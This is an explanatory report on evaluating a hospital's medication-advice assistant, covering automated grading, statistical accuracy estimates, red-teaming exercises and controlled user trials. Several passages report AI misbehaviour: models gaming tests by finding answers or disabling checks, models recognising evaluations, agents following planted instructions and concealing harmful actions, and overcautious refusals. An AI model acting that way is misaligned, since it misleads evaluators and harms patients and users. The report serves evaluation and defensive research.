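A representative sample is not enough to test whether the grader catches rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none, and a useless grader that marked every answer safe would agree with the pharmacists almost perfectly. The hospital should therefore add failures of its own. Pharmacists could write 200 dangerous answers, mix them with safe ones and count how many of the dangerous ones the grader flags.

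If the grader flags 190 of the 200 invented errors, it catches 95% of dangerous answers, and the hospital needs about 3,150 questions instead of 2,995 to make up for those it misses. If it flags 3% of the answers in the real run, pharmacists have about 95 answers to mark, which is three hours' work, compared with about 105 hours for the whole set. The saving depends on the invented errors being as hard to spot as real ones, so the pharmacists should base them on mistakes the assistant made during tuning.

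For common faults, such as unclear answers, evaluators can correct the grader's average with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected score = grader's average on all answers + average of (human mark − grader's mark) on the sample.

Suppose the grader passes 96% of 5,000 answers as clear. On a random sample of 400 of those answers, it passes 96.5%, while pharmacists pass 93%. Subtracting the 3.5-point difference from 96% gives a corrected score of 92.5%. This corrects for the grader's leniency, but the small sample limits precision. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 points at best, compared with about ±2.5 from the pharmacists' 400 marks alone and ±0.7 if they had marked all 5,000 answers.

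Human readers also catch faults that nobody designed the grader to look for. In the housing test, automated scoring missed invented content and broken prompt templates, which NFHA found by checking the raw data manually. NFHA also warned that a supplier can withdraw a grader model. A hospital that wants to compare this year's results with next year's should keep a set of answers marked by pharmacists, so that it can check any replacement grader against the same marks.

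Automation can also influence the choice of what to measure. Checking whether an answer contains the phone number is much easier than judging whether a frightened patient would feel able to ring it. The International Network warns that evaluators may gradually favour whatever a machine can score, and wants them to decide explicitly whether to automate grading.

### Debugging the run

Evaluators should begin with a small run and read the transcripts before they pay for a large one, because a fault can easily look like a good result. If a broken template leaves the discharge letter out of the prompt, the assistant may refer every question to the pharmacy. It would then give no dangerous answers and pass the safety test, but anyone who read ten transcripts would see the problem.

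The International Network lists shortcuts that models also find in tests, such as searching online for a benchmark's answers, disabling checks that fail and finding solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can turn off internet access and isolate the environment. They can also use another model to scan transcripts for cheating, as long as they compare some of its findings with human judgements. To detect a badly hosted model, they can compare early results with the developer's published scores.

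A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with real users. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The result does not show how much recognising a test changed the models' behaviour. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the gap with people may well have closed.

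Some models' written reasoning includes the suspicion that they are being tested. The International Network wants evaluators to report this alongside the results, but notes that a model may recognise a test without any mention of it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. The best available remedy is to make the test look like real use. A pharmacist might write "What is the recommended action following a missed dose of apixaban?", whereas a patient would type "forgot my blood thinner last nite do i take 2 now". The hospital could run both kinds of question and compare the error rates. A difference might come from the model recognising the test or from the spelling, but in either case the hospital should use the error rate for the realistic questions.

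### What a score estimates

After a clean run, evaluators have to decide what the score measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of a similar kind that the benchmark could have included.

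The two estimates can be almost identical but have different margins of error. For example, on a test of 200 questions about food and storage, the assistant always answers 160 correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. The table gives the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Times each question is asked | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
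|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| 5 | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |
| 50 | ±0.4 | ±2.8 |

Repeating the same questions averages out the luck in the assistant's answers, so the first margin shrinks towards zero. The second stays above 2.7 points however often staff repeat the test, because the 200 questions they wrote might be unusually easy. Only adding new questions can reduce that uncertainty. Patients will ask questions that aren't in the test, so the hospital needs the second margin.

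Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who saw only the benchmark comparison might pay more for an advantage that would disappear on new questions.

AI 800-3 proposes estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It treats each result as the product of how able the AI model is and how difficult the question is. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly. A simple GLMM is then

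ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *θ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ, where *b*ⱼ ~ N(0, *σ*²).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. On the right, *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the easiness of the question, which is negative for hard questions. The formula treats the easiness values as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, to account for possible questions that nobody wrote. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed abilities and random questions.

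Generalized accuracy is the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ + *b*)) over that distribution of *b*. If *θ*ᵢ is 2.2, the AI model answers a question of average difficulty correctly 90% of the time. But if *σ* is 2, its generalized accuracy is about 80%, because hard questions reduce the average by more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). A well-specified generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower margins of error.

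It also revealed differences that an average hides. In GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. People and models may struggle with different things, or the labels may be wrong. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, their performance on the tables varied less from one attempt to the next but more between questions.

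The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. The simple formula above, for example, assumes that the same questions are hard for every AI model. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a question with an extreme difficulty estimate may have a faulty answer key. The method also works better for ordinary accuracy scores than for very rare failures. If the assistant gives no dangerous answers in 3,150 attempts, the hospital cannot use the data to estimate which questions are riskiest and has to rely on the simpler upper bound.

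### Writing the report

A useful report lets someone else repeat the test and keeps readers from concluding more than the results support. The International Network recommends keeping the full logs of the system's answers and the grader's marks, along with the model version, the host, the exact test code and all the settings. The report should also include results for individual questions, since an overall average could hide a cluster of errors about one drug.

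The hospital's headline finding might read: "In November 2026, version 2.3 gave no dangerous answers to 3,150 written questions about missed doses of blood thinners. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 on similar questions." This wording is much better than "99.9% safe", which leaves out the date, the version and the subject. The report should also state how the questions differed from those real patients ask.

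The score a system needs depends on how its answers are used. Researchers at Princeton University point out that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person works alongside the system but not when it acts alone. Nobody checks the assistant's answers before patients see them, so 90% may not be enough for the hospital.

NFHA asked NIST to recommend what evaluators should do when a test reveals harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. The hospital can set its own procedure in the test plan. For example, if the run produces even one dangerous answer, the company must find and correct the cause, and the pharmacists must write a new evaluation set before the company tries again.

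## Red-teaming generative models

Pharmacists wrote every question for the hospital's automated run in advance, so no question depended on the assistant's previous answer. A real patient who wants to take fewer tablets and receives only a phone number may rephrase the question, add a detail or argue. Red-teaming tests how a system responds to such follow-ups. People or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, adjusting each attempt based on the last, so that the developer can find and fix the faults.

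### One term for several activities

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes this older practice as a search for problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system".

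Security teams still use the term in roughly that sense. They imagine a particular adversary, such as a criminal gang, and look for every way it could reach its goal, including tricking a receptionist. AI developers often use the term more narrowly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, uses it to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model.

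US agencies also define red-teaming differently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to the 2023 framework. It defines red-teaming as a structured exercise to find flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. NIST adds that testers often work with the system's developers, and it groups red-teaming with focus groups and field tests as a form of public feedback. Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, define it in *AI Red Teaming* as a third-party safety and security evaluation. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a developer's own staff.

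If the software company tells the hospital that it has red-teamed the assistant, the hospital has learned very little, because red-teaming can mean that outside specialists spent a month trying to steal patient records or that two employees spent an afternoon typing rude questions. The hospital should ask who tested what, against which rule and for how long.

### What it adds to a fixed test set

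As a simple safety measure, Anthropic's researchers once started each conversation with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Tests with fixed prompts had suggested that this made large models less toxic. But when Ganguli's team asked people to attack the models, harmful responses were no harder to get from models given the examples than from models with almost no guidance. The fixed prompts may have been less hostile than a person who can reply to the model.

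Red-teamers can also find kinds of failure that nobody has listed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on the work of Microsoft's red team. It points out that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, while a red team can explore new ones and fit its tests to a particular product. For example, the team played a user in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, and began working with experts in psychology and medicine to write guidelines on which replies are risky.

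A single failure is informative if testers can reproduce it. One conversation in which the assistant tells a patient to halve a heart tablet proves that this can happen, however many safe answers came before. Testers try things that few patients would, so the hospital still needs the automated run to estimate how often patients would receive such advice. NIST (2025) combined model tests, red-teaming and field tests in its ARIA pilot.

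### Choosing the harm, the rule and the user

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a harm that could occur in the real world and working back to how someone might bring it about. NIST's profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, loss of privacy, can arise at every level. The other 11 fall roughly into three groups:

- **Faults in the model or its parts:** false content stated with confidence, which NIST calls confabulation; dangerous or hateful content; harmful bias; and components from other suppliers that nobody can trace.
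- **Misuse and unhealthy use:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; obscene or abusive content; disinformation; cyberattacks; and people trusting an AI system too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
- **Effects on society:** environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property.

A list like this prevents oversights, but "dangerous content" is too vague for a tester to judge whether an attempt has succeeded. The hospital therefore uses the rule in its statement of purpose that the assistant gives no dosing advice to a patient who asks to change a dose. In the exercise, an answer fails if a patient could use anything in it to decide on a different dose.

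Next, the hospital decides whom the testers should imitate. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and thinks harmful content is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident. The hospital chooses a patient who feels dizzy, blames the tablets and wants to take fewer. The patient has a phone but no technical skill, and will try up to ten times in an evening. To test whether records could be stolen, the hospital would need different testers who could imitate a skilled attacker.

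### Recruiting testers and deciding what they can see

NIST describes four kinds of red team. The first consists of members of the public, who bring varied experience and work best in large numbers. The second consists of experts in a subject such as medicine or cybersecurity. The third combines the two so that experts can check or improve what the public writes, which helps when experts are scarce. In the fourth, AI does some of the testing alongside people.

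A combined team suits the hospital, so it recruits 12 people: six former patients and carers, who know how people really ask questions; four pharmacists from another hospital, who can recognise a partial answer that would tempt someone to skip a tablet; and two security testers. None of them helped to build the assistant.

The team writes 30 goals, each with an invented patient, a discharge letter and a dose the patient wants to change. Each tester takes five goals and makes ten attempts at each. Two testers work on each goal, so the exercise produces 600 conversations. At four minutes an attempt, that is 40 hours of testing.

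*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) provides a bank of questions for planning an exercise. One is whether testers have the same resources as the adversary they imitate. The hospital therefore gives its testers a copy of the finished product with every filter on and no real patients' records. Developers sometimes give experts a model without its safeguards, which shows what the model could do if those safeguards failed but not what today's users will encounter.

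Pay also affects how testers work. Anthropic paid most of its testers for each set of five conversations, and some reused one template with different words because it was quick. The hospital should pay by the hour. It should also leave testers some time without assigned goals. Feffer and colleagues found that precise instructions can steer testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can produce results of little practical use.

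### Recording attempts and settling disagreements

As in the automated run, the hospital has to keep full logs, this time including the goal and number of each attempt. If it saves only the failures, nobody can later work out how hard they were to produce.

Then someone has to decide which attempts succeeded, and people disagree about this more than one might expect. In Anthropic's study, three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks that the testers had already rated themselves. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.32. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

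kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two pharmacists label the hospital's 600 conversations, and each marks 60 as failures. They give the same label to 540 conversations, or 90%. Two people who each marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Of the 90 conversations that at least one pharmacist called a failure, they agreed on 30.

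The hospital should first have the pharmacists label the same 50 conversations, discuss their differences and make the rule more precise. After that, they work separately, and a third pharmacist decides the cases they disagree on. If disagreements remain common, the problem is probably the rule. An AI grader could help sort the conversations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found such graders less reliable in specialised fields like medicine than for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech.

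### Fixing and retesting

A model may fail only some of the time, so staff should repeat each failed conversation before the company changes anything. Suppose one conversation fails in 20% of repeats. Ten clean repeats after the fix would be weak evidence that it worked, because there would be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting them even if the fix did nothing. Thirty clean repeats would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

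The fix can also cause new problems. Feffer and colleagues cite research on models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. The hospital's assistant might start referring every question that contains a number and exceed its 15% limit on referrals. So staff should rerun the ordinary questions as well as the failed conversations, and the testers should then try new attacks on the new version. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 language models.

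### The main exercises so far

Ganguli and colleagues ran one of the first large red-teaming exercises and published the data. They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The testers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types, and about 50 testers made roughly 80% of the attacks. By an automatic score of harmlessness, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. But the testers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size for any type.

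The next year, a public red-teaming event was held at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public assessment of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models on 21 topics, from hacking to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, which was enough to collect a wide range of ideas but not to explore many of them in depth.

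Microsoft's review covers more than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 products up to October 2024. The team found that simple techniques often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and that some serious faults had nothing to do with the AI model. In one video-processing application, an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The review offers case studies instead of success rates, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

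Recent exercises focus on AI agents, which can do damage through their actions as well as their writing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by the company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and leading AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, for example by disclosing someone else's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed on every kind of behaviour tested. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

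Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average when attackers placed instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page, compared with 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. This matters even for the hospital's simple assistant, because it reads letters and leaflets that other people wrote. The company should control who can add text to the leaflet store.

A second Gray Swan competition, with AISI and CAISI among the partners, dealt only with such planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. The share of attempts that succeeded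 ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Both companies have since released newer models. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests help because, unlike fixed tests, real attackers keep adapting.

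| Exercise | Testers | Systems tested | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Four types of model in three sizes | 38,961 attacks |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 attendees | 8 models | More than 17,000 conversations |
| Microsoft, 2021–2024 | An in-house team, with outside experts for some subjects | More than 100 products | More than 80 operations |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 participants | 22 models in 44 scenarios | About 1.8 million attempts |
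| Agent competition, 2026 | 464 participants | 13 models in 41 scenarios | 271,588 attempts |

### People, programs and mixed teams

Large groups of testers from the public cover many everyday situations at a low price per attempt. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, all 38,961 attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages. But Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with limited time returned to subjects where they succeeded easily. Ganguli's team saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained on some code. The team also could not tell whether testers who asked about weapons or drugs knew enough to judge the answers.

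Experts can pursue such subjects in depth, sometimes for months. Organisations rarely publish what these experts cost, so it is hard for outsiders to budget for a similar exercise. Experts may also overlook dangers outside their field. A pharmacist might never think to question the assistant the way a frightened teenager would when asking on her grandfather's behalf.

Programs can send thousands of variations of an attack and repeat each one to see how often it works. Microsoft's team built a tool for this, PyRIT, after it had more products than people could test by hand. NIST notes that AI-led testing can cost less than using people alone, and that people and AI may be better at finding different harms. But a program recognises only the failures its grader can detect. If the grader was trained on examples of insults but not of subtle medical errors, the program will report plenty of insults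 and no medical errors.

| Team | Covers well | Main cost | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Everyday phrasing and varied experience | Recruiting and paying many people | Subjects that take expertise or time |
| Experts | Specialised harms in depth | High hourly pay | Problems outside their own fields |
| Programs | Many variations, with repeats | Computing, set-up and checking | New harms, and errors the grader cannot recognise |
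| Mixed | Variations on failures that people discovered | Staff and computing together | Whatever neither the people nor the grader thinks to look for |

Neither Microsoft's team nor Anthropic's tested one system with both people and programs and compared what each found, so the case for mixed teams rests more on experience and common sense than on measurement. In the hospital, people could find the first failures, and a program could then try 100 variations of each to see how far the problem extends. Pharmacists would still have to mark the answers.

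### Why success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a prohibited result, but organisations count attempts differently. In the 2026 competition, participants could make several attempts before submitting one for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. In the 2025 competition, successes were about 3.4% of attempts, but the organisers divided them by user sessions and reported an average of 12.7%. Comparing that 12.7% with the 3.2% from 2026 would wrongly suggest that the success rate fell by about three quarters in a year, when the rate per attempt barely changed.

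The number of attempts allowed per goal affects the reported success rate even more. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. An organisation that allows one attempt reports 5%. One that allows ten, and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works, reports 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same model.

One cannot convert the first figure directly into the second, because goals differ in difficulty. The table shows three models with the same 5% success rate on a single attempt.

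| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every goal | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for one goal in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published research that compared attack success rates measured in different ways. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival's. For the first figure, a request counted as successful if a classifier accepted the best of 392 responses, while the second figure was based on a single response. The new method may still be better, but readers cannot tell from those two figures.

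Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe systems. If *α* is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

*α* × (share of real successes it recognises) + (1 − *α*) × (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On system B, it labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. System B looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

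Some tests also count harmless behaviour as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in a published set of requests that supposedly violated companies' rules. They considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy and the other nine borderline or plainly allowed, so a model that answered those nine had not necessarily done anything wrong.

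To compare two assistants fairly, the hospital would give them the same goals, similar testers and the same number of attempts, and have the same pharmacists mark the answers without knowing which one produced them. Comparing the suppliers' own success rates instead would be close to meaningless. The hospital should also check the marking separately for each assistant.

### What a clean result is worth

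Suppose the testers find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of this result depends on two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the exercise would have found a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it would have found one in an acceptably safe system. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

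(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A hospital that thought the assistant equally likely to be safe or unsafe could now put the chance that it is unsafe at one in ten. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if one prompt in 1,000 caused harm in an unsafe system and one in 2,000 did in a safe one. But if the testers would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, the ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence about whether the system is safe. An attack success rate for one system cannot distinguish these cases.

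Kaur, who works in the research lab of a security company, chose these values as illustrations, and the hospital does not know its own. It could estimate them roughly by asking the company for a second copy of the assistant with a deliberate weakness, such as instructions that omit the rule about doses. The testers would attack both copies without knowing which was which. If they failed to break the weakened copy, their failure to break the other would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

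### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, by Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and the DEF CON organisers. All six found problematic behaviour, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. Reports often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the developer had fixed the faults. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures regulators.

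They still see some value in the method. In each of the six cases, red-teamers uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Anthropic also used the attacks to train a model that scores answers for harmlessness, and used those scores to make its chatbots safer, so an exercise can do good without stopping a release. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system will ever be unbreakable and that the aim should be to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. That standard is sensible for theft or fraud, but it doesn't fit the dizzy patient, who isn't making that calculation and may be harmed by a single bad answer.

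The criticism is most persuasive when nobody has said what will happen if the system fails. Feffer and colleagues list the acceptable level of risk among the questions to answer before an exercise starts. The hospital could extend the rule from its automated run to red-teaming, so that one dangerous answer the testers can reproduce stops the launch until the company has fixed the cause.

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red-teaming concentrates on models and neglects the organisations and people around them. They want teams to question a project from inception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement, and to ask at the start whether it needs AI. The hospital's plan illustrates the problem, because testers will record a success when the assistant refers a patient to the phone line, even if the line has closed for the night and the patient still has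 no answer.

Microsoft's team partly meets this objection by attacking whole products, which is how it found the outdated video component. But much of the wider version of red-teaming overlaps with defining a project's purpose and assessing its impacts, and a term that covers every critical question about a project will be even harder to write into a contract. The hospital could keep "red-teaming" for the attacks and still ask one of its testers to check whether a referral reaches a person who answers the phone.

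Standards such as the red-teaming parts of ISO/IEC 42119 could settle some of this, but agreeing on a method will be hard. Microsoft's team lists standardisation among its open questions and warns that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. Spring and Bawa would rather fit red-teaming into the methods that engineers have used to test software for over four decades. It would probably be most useful to standardise the report first, so that it covers the rule, the testers and their access, the attempts allowed per goal, how judges decided, and the risks that nobody tested. This would leave testers free to invent new attacks and let buyers see what a success rate means.

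### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers may spend hours provoking a system into producing threats, abuse or encouragement of self-harm, and someone then has to read and label the results. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the work can cause psychological harm. Even the hospital's exercise could be distressing, because a tester who plays a desperate patient may draw on a real illness or a death in the family.

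Ganguli's team interviewed specialists in content moderation before designing its study. The team warned testers about what they might see and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers saw a short preview of each conversation and could skip it. They also had a group chat with one another and the researchers, and could answer a survey about their emotions after every ten tasks. Most reported low levels of negative feeling, and some found the work fun. This evidence is encouraging but limited because people who found the work upsetting may have been less likely to continue or to answer the survey.

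NIST recommends informed consent and compensation for people who take part in this kind of feedback. Microsoft's team adds that testers need mental health support and a way to stop when they have to. For the hospital, this means describing the content before anyone signs up, keeping sessions short and paying for the full session if a tester leaves early. It should give the same protection to the pharmacists who label the conversations, because they will read the worst ones several times.

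## Testing with users and in realistic conditions

Suppose the hospital's assistant has passed its automated run and red-teamers could not make it fail. Pharmacists marked every answer as if the patient would read it, understand it and follow it. A real patient may skim the answer, misread the time limit on a late dose, or ask her sister instead. The hospital can still only guess that between one in five and four in five patients would act on a wrong answer without checking. Red-teamers can't narrow that range, because they are trying to cause a failure and are not deciding how to take their own medicine.

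Fixed questions also include the facts that the pharmacist who wrote them thought relevant, but patients leave out details they don't know are important.

### A model's score and its users' results

Medical advice provides some of the clearest evidence that good answers from a model are not enough to help users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups could each consult a different language model. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and marked them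 against doctors' answers.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They chose the right response no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

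The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People then often failed to pick out the correct suggestion. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that people finally listed. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

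Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly correlated with the human ones. If the software company offers to test the assistant on 10,000 simulated patients, the hospital can use the results to find faults, but it still needs to test with people.

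The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and the participants were only imagining they were ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so these percentages are a poor guide to what patients would achieve today. The hospital's assistant also has the discharge letter, so patients don't have to describe the medicines listed there. But they still have to mention the ibuprofen they bought yesterday and act on the right sentence in the reply.

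### Designs in order of realism

Organisations can test with people in several ways. The table starts with the most artificial.

| Design | What happens | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory user study | A few people work through invented cases while researchers watch | Confusing wording and misread answers | Few participants, who know that someone is watching |
| Controlled trial | Chance decides who uses the system and who uses the current alternative | Whether the system changes people's decisions | Invented cases carry no real stakes, while real ones can cause harm |
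| Shadow running | The system answers real questions, but nobody uses its output | How it copes with real questions and records | No information about how people react |
| Limited pilot | A small group relies on the system under close supervision | Real use, extra workload and unexpected questions | Too few users to reveal rare harms |
| Field test | People use the system in their ordinary surroundings while researchers observe | How it fits into daily life | Little control over what happens |

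The order is only approximate. A controlled trial can enrol real patients and be as realistic as a pilot, and shadow running includes real questions but no human reactions. People also use the terms loosely, so the hospital should ask what a supplier's "field test" involved.

The participants in any test should resemble the people who will use the system. NIST's *Measure*, the part of its playbook on gathering evidence, recommends testing prototypes with users early and throughout development, and reporting results separately for groups such as older people or those with disabilities. If half the hospital's patients are over 70, the hospital would learn very little from a trial on university students.

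### The hospital's choice

The hospital chooses a controlled trial with invented cases. In its statement of purpose, it promises fewer mistakes than patients make with the leaflet and the phone line alone, so it needs a comparison to test that promise.

A pilot would be more realistic, but it would reveal little about the most serious harm. If 200 patients asked about four questions each, the pilot would produce about 800 questions, of which about 40 would concern blood thinners. An assistant exactly at the limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000 would probably give one such answer or none, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about how patients respond to dangerous answers. In an invented case, staff can plant a wrong answer and see who acts on it without hurting anyone.

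Staff recruit about 600 former patients and carers. Each receives an invented discharge letter, a week's supply of dummy tablets and a problem, such as having missed last night's blood thinner. Half use the assistant, and the rest use the leaflet and a phone line that closes at 8 p.m., as the real one does. Participants then put the next day's tablets into a pill box, and pharmacists check the boxes without knowing which participants used the assistant. Checking the boxes is better than asking people whether they understood, because people who misread an answer often think they understood it. With about 290 people in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mistake rate from 30% to 20%.

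Another 100 people receive a planted wrong answer about a missed dose. If 35 of them follow it, the 95% interval for the share who would act on such an answer is roughly 26% to 45%, much narrower than the original guess. The executives should still base their risk limit on the pessimistic figure of four in five, because people may treat dummy tablets differently from their own. But if a third of people follow a wrong answer without checking, the hospital has good reason to add a reminder to check with a pharmacist.

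Before the trial, staff should watch about ten people use the assistant, so that they can find problems such as a confusing button before recruiting 600 participants. They can also add shadow running at little cost. Pharmacists on the phone line would type callers' questions into the assistant, with callers' permission, but answer the calls themselves without using its replies. This would supply real questions to compare with the invented ones.

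An afternoon's trial cannot show what patients will do once they are used to the assistant. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it, so no test before release can fully predict what happens afterwards.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

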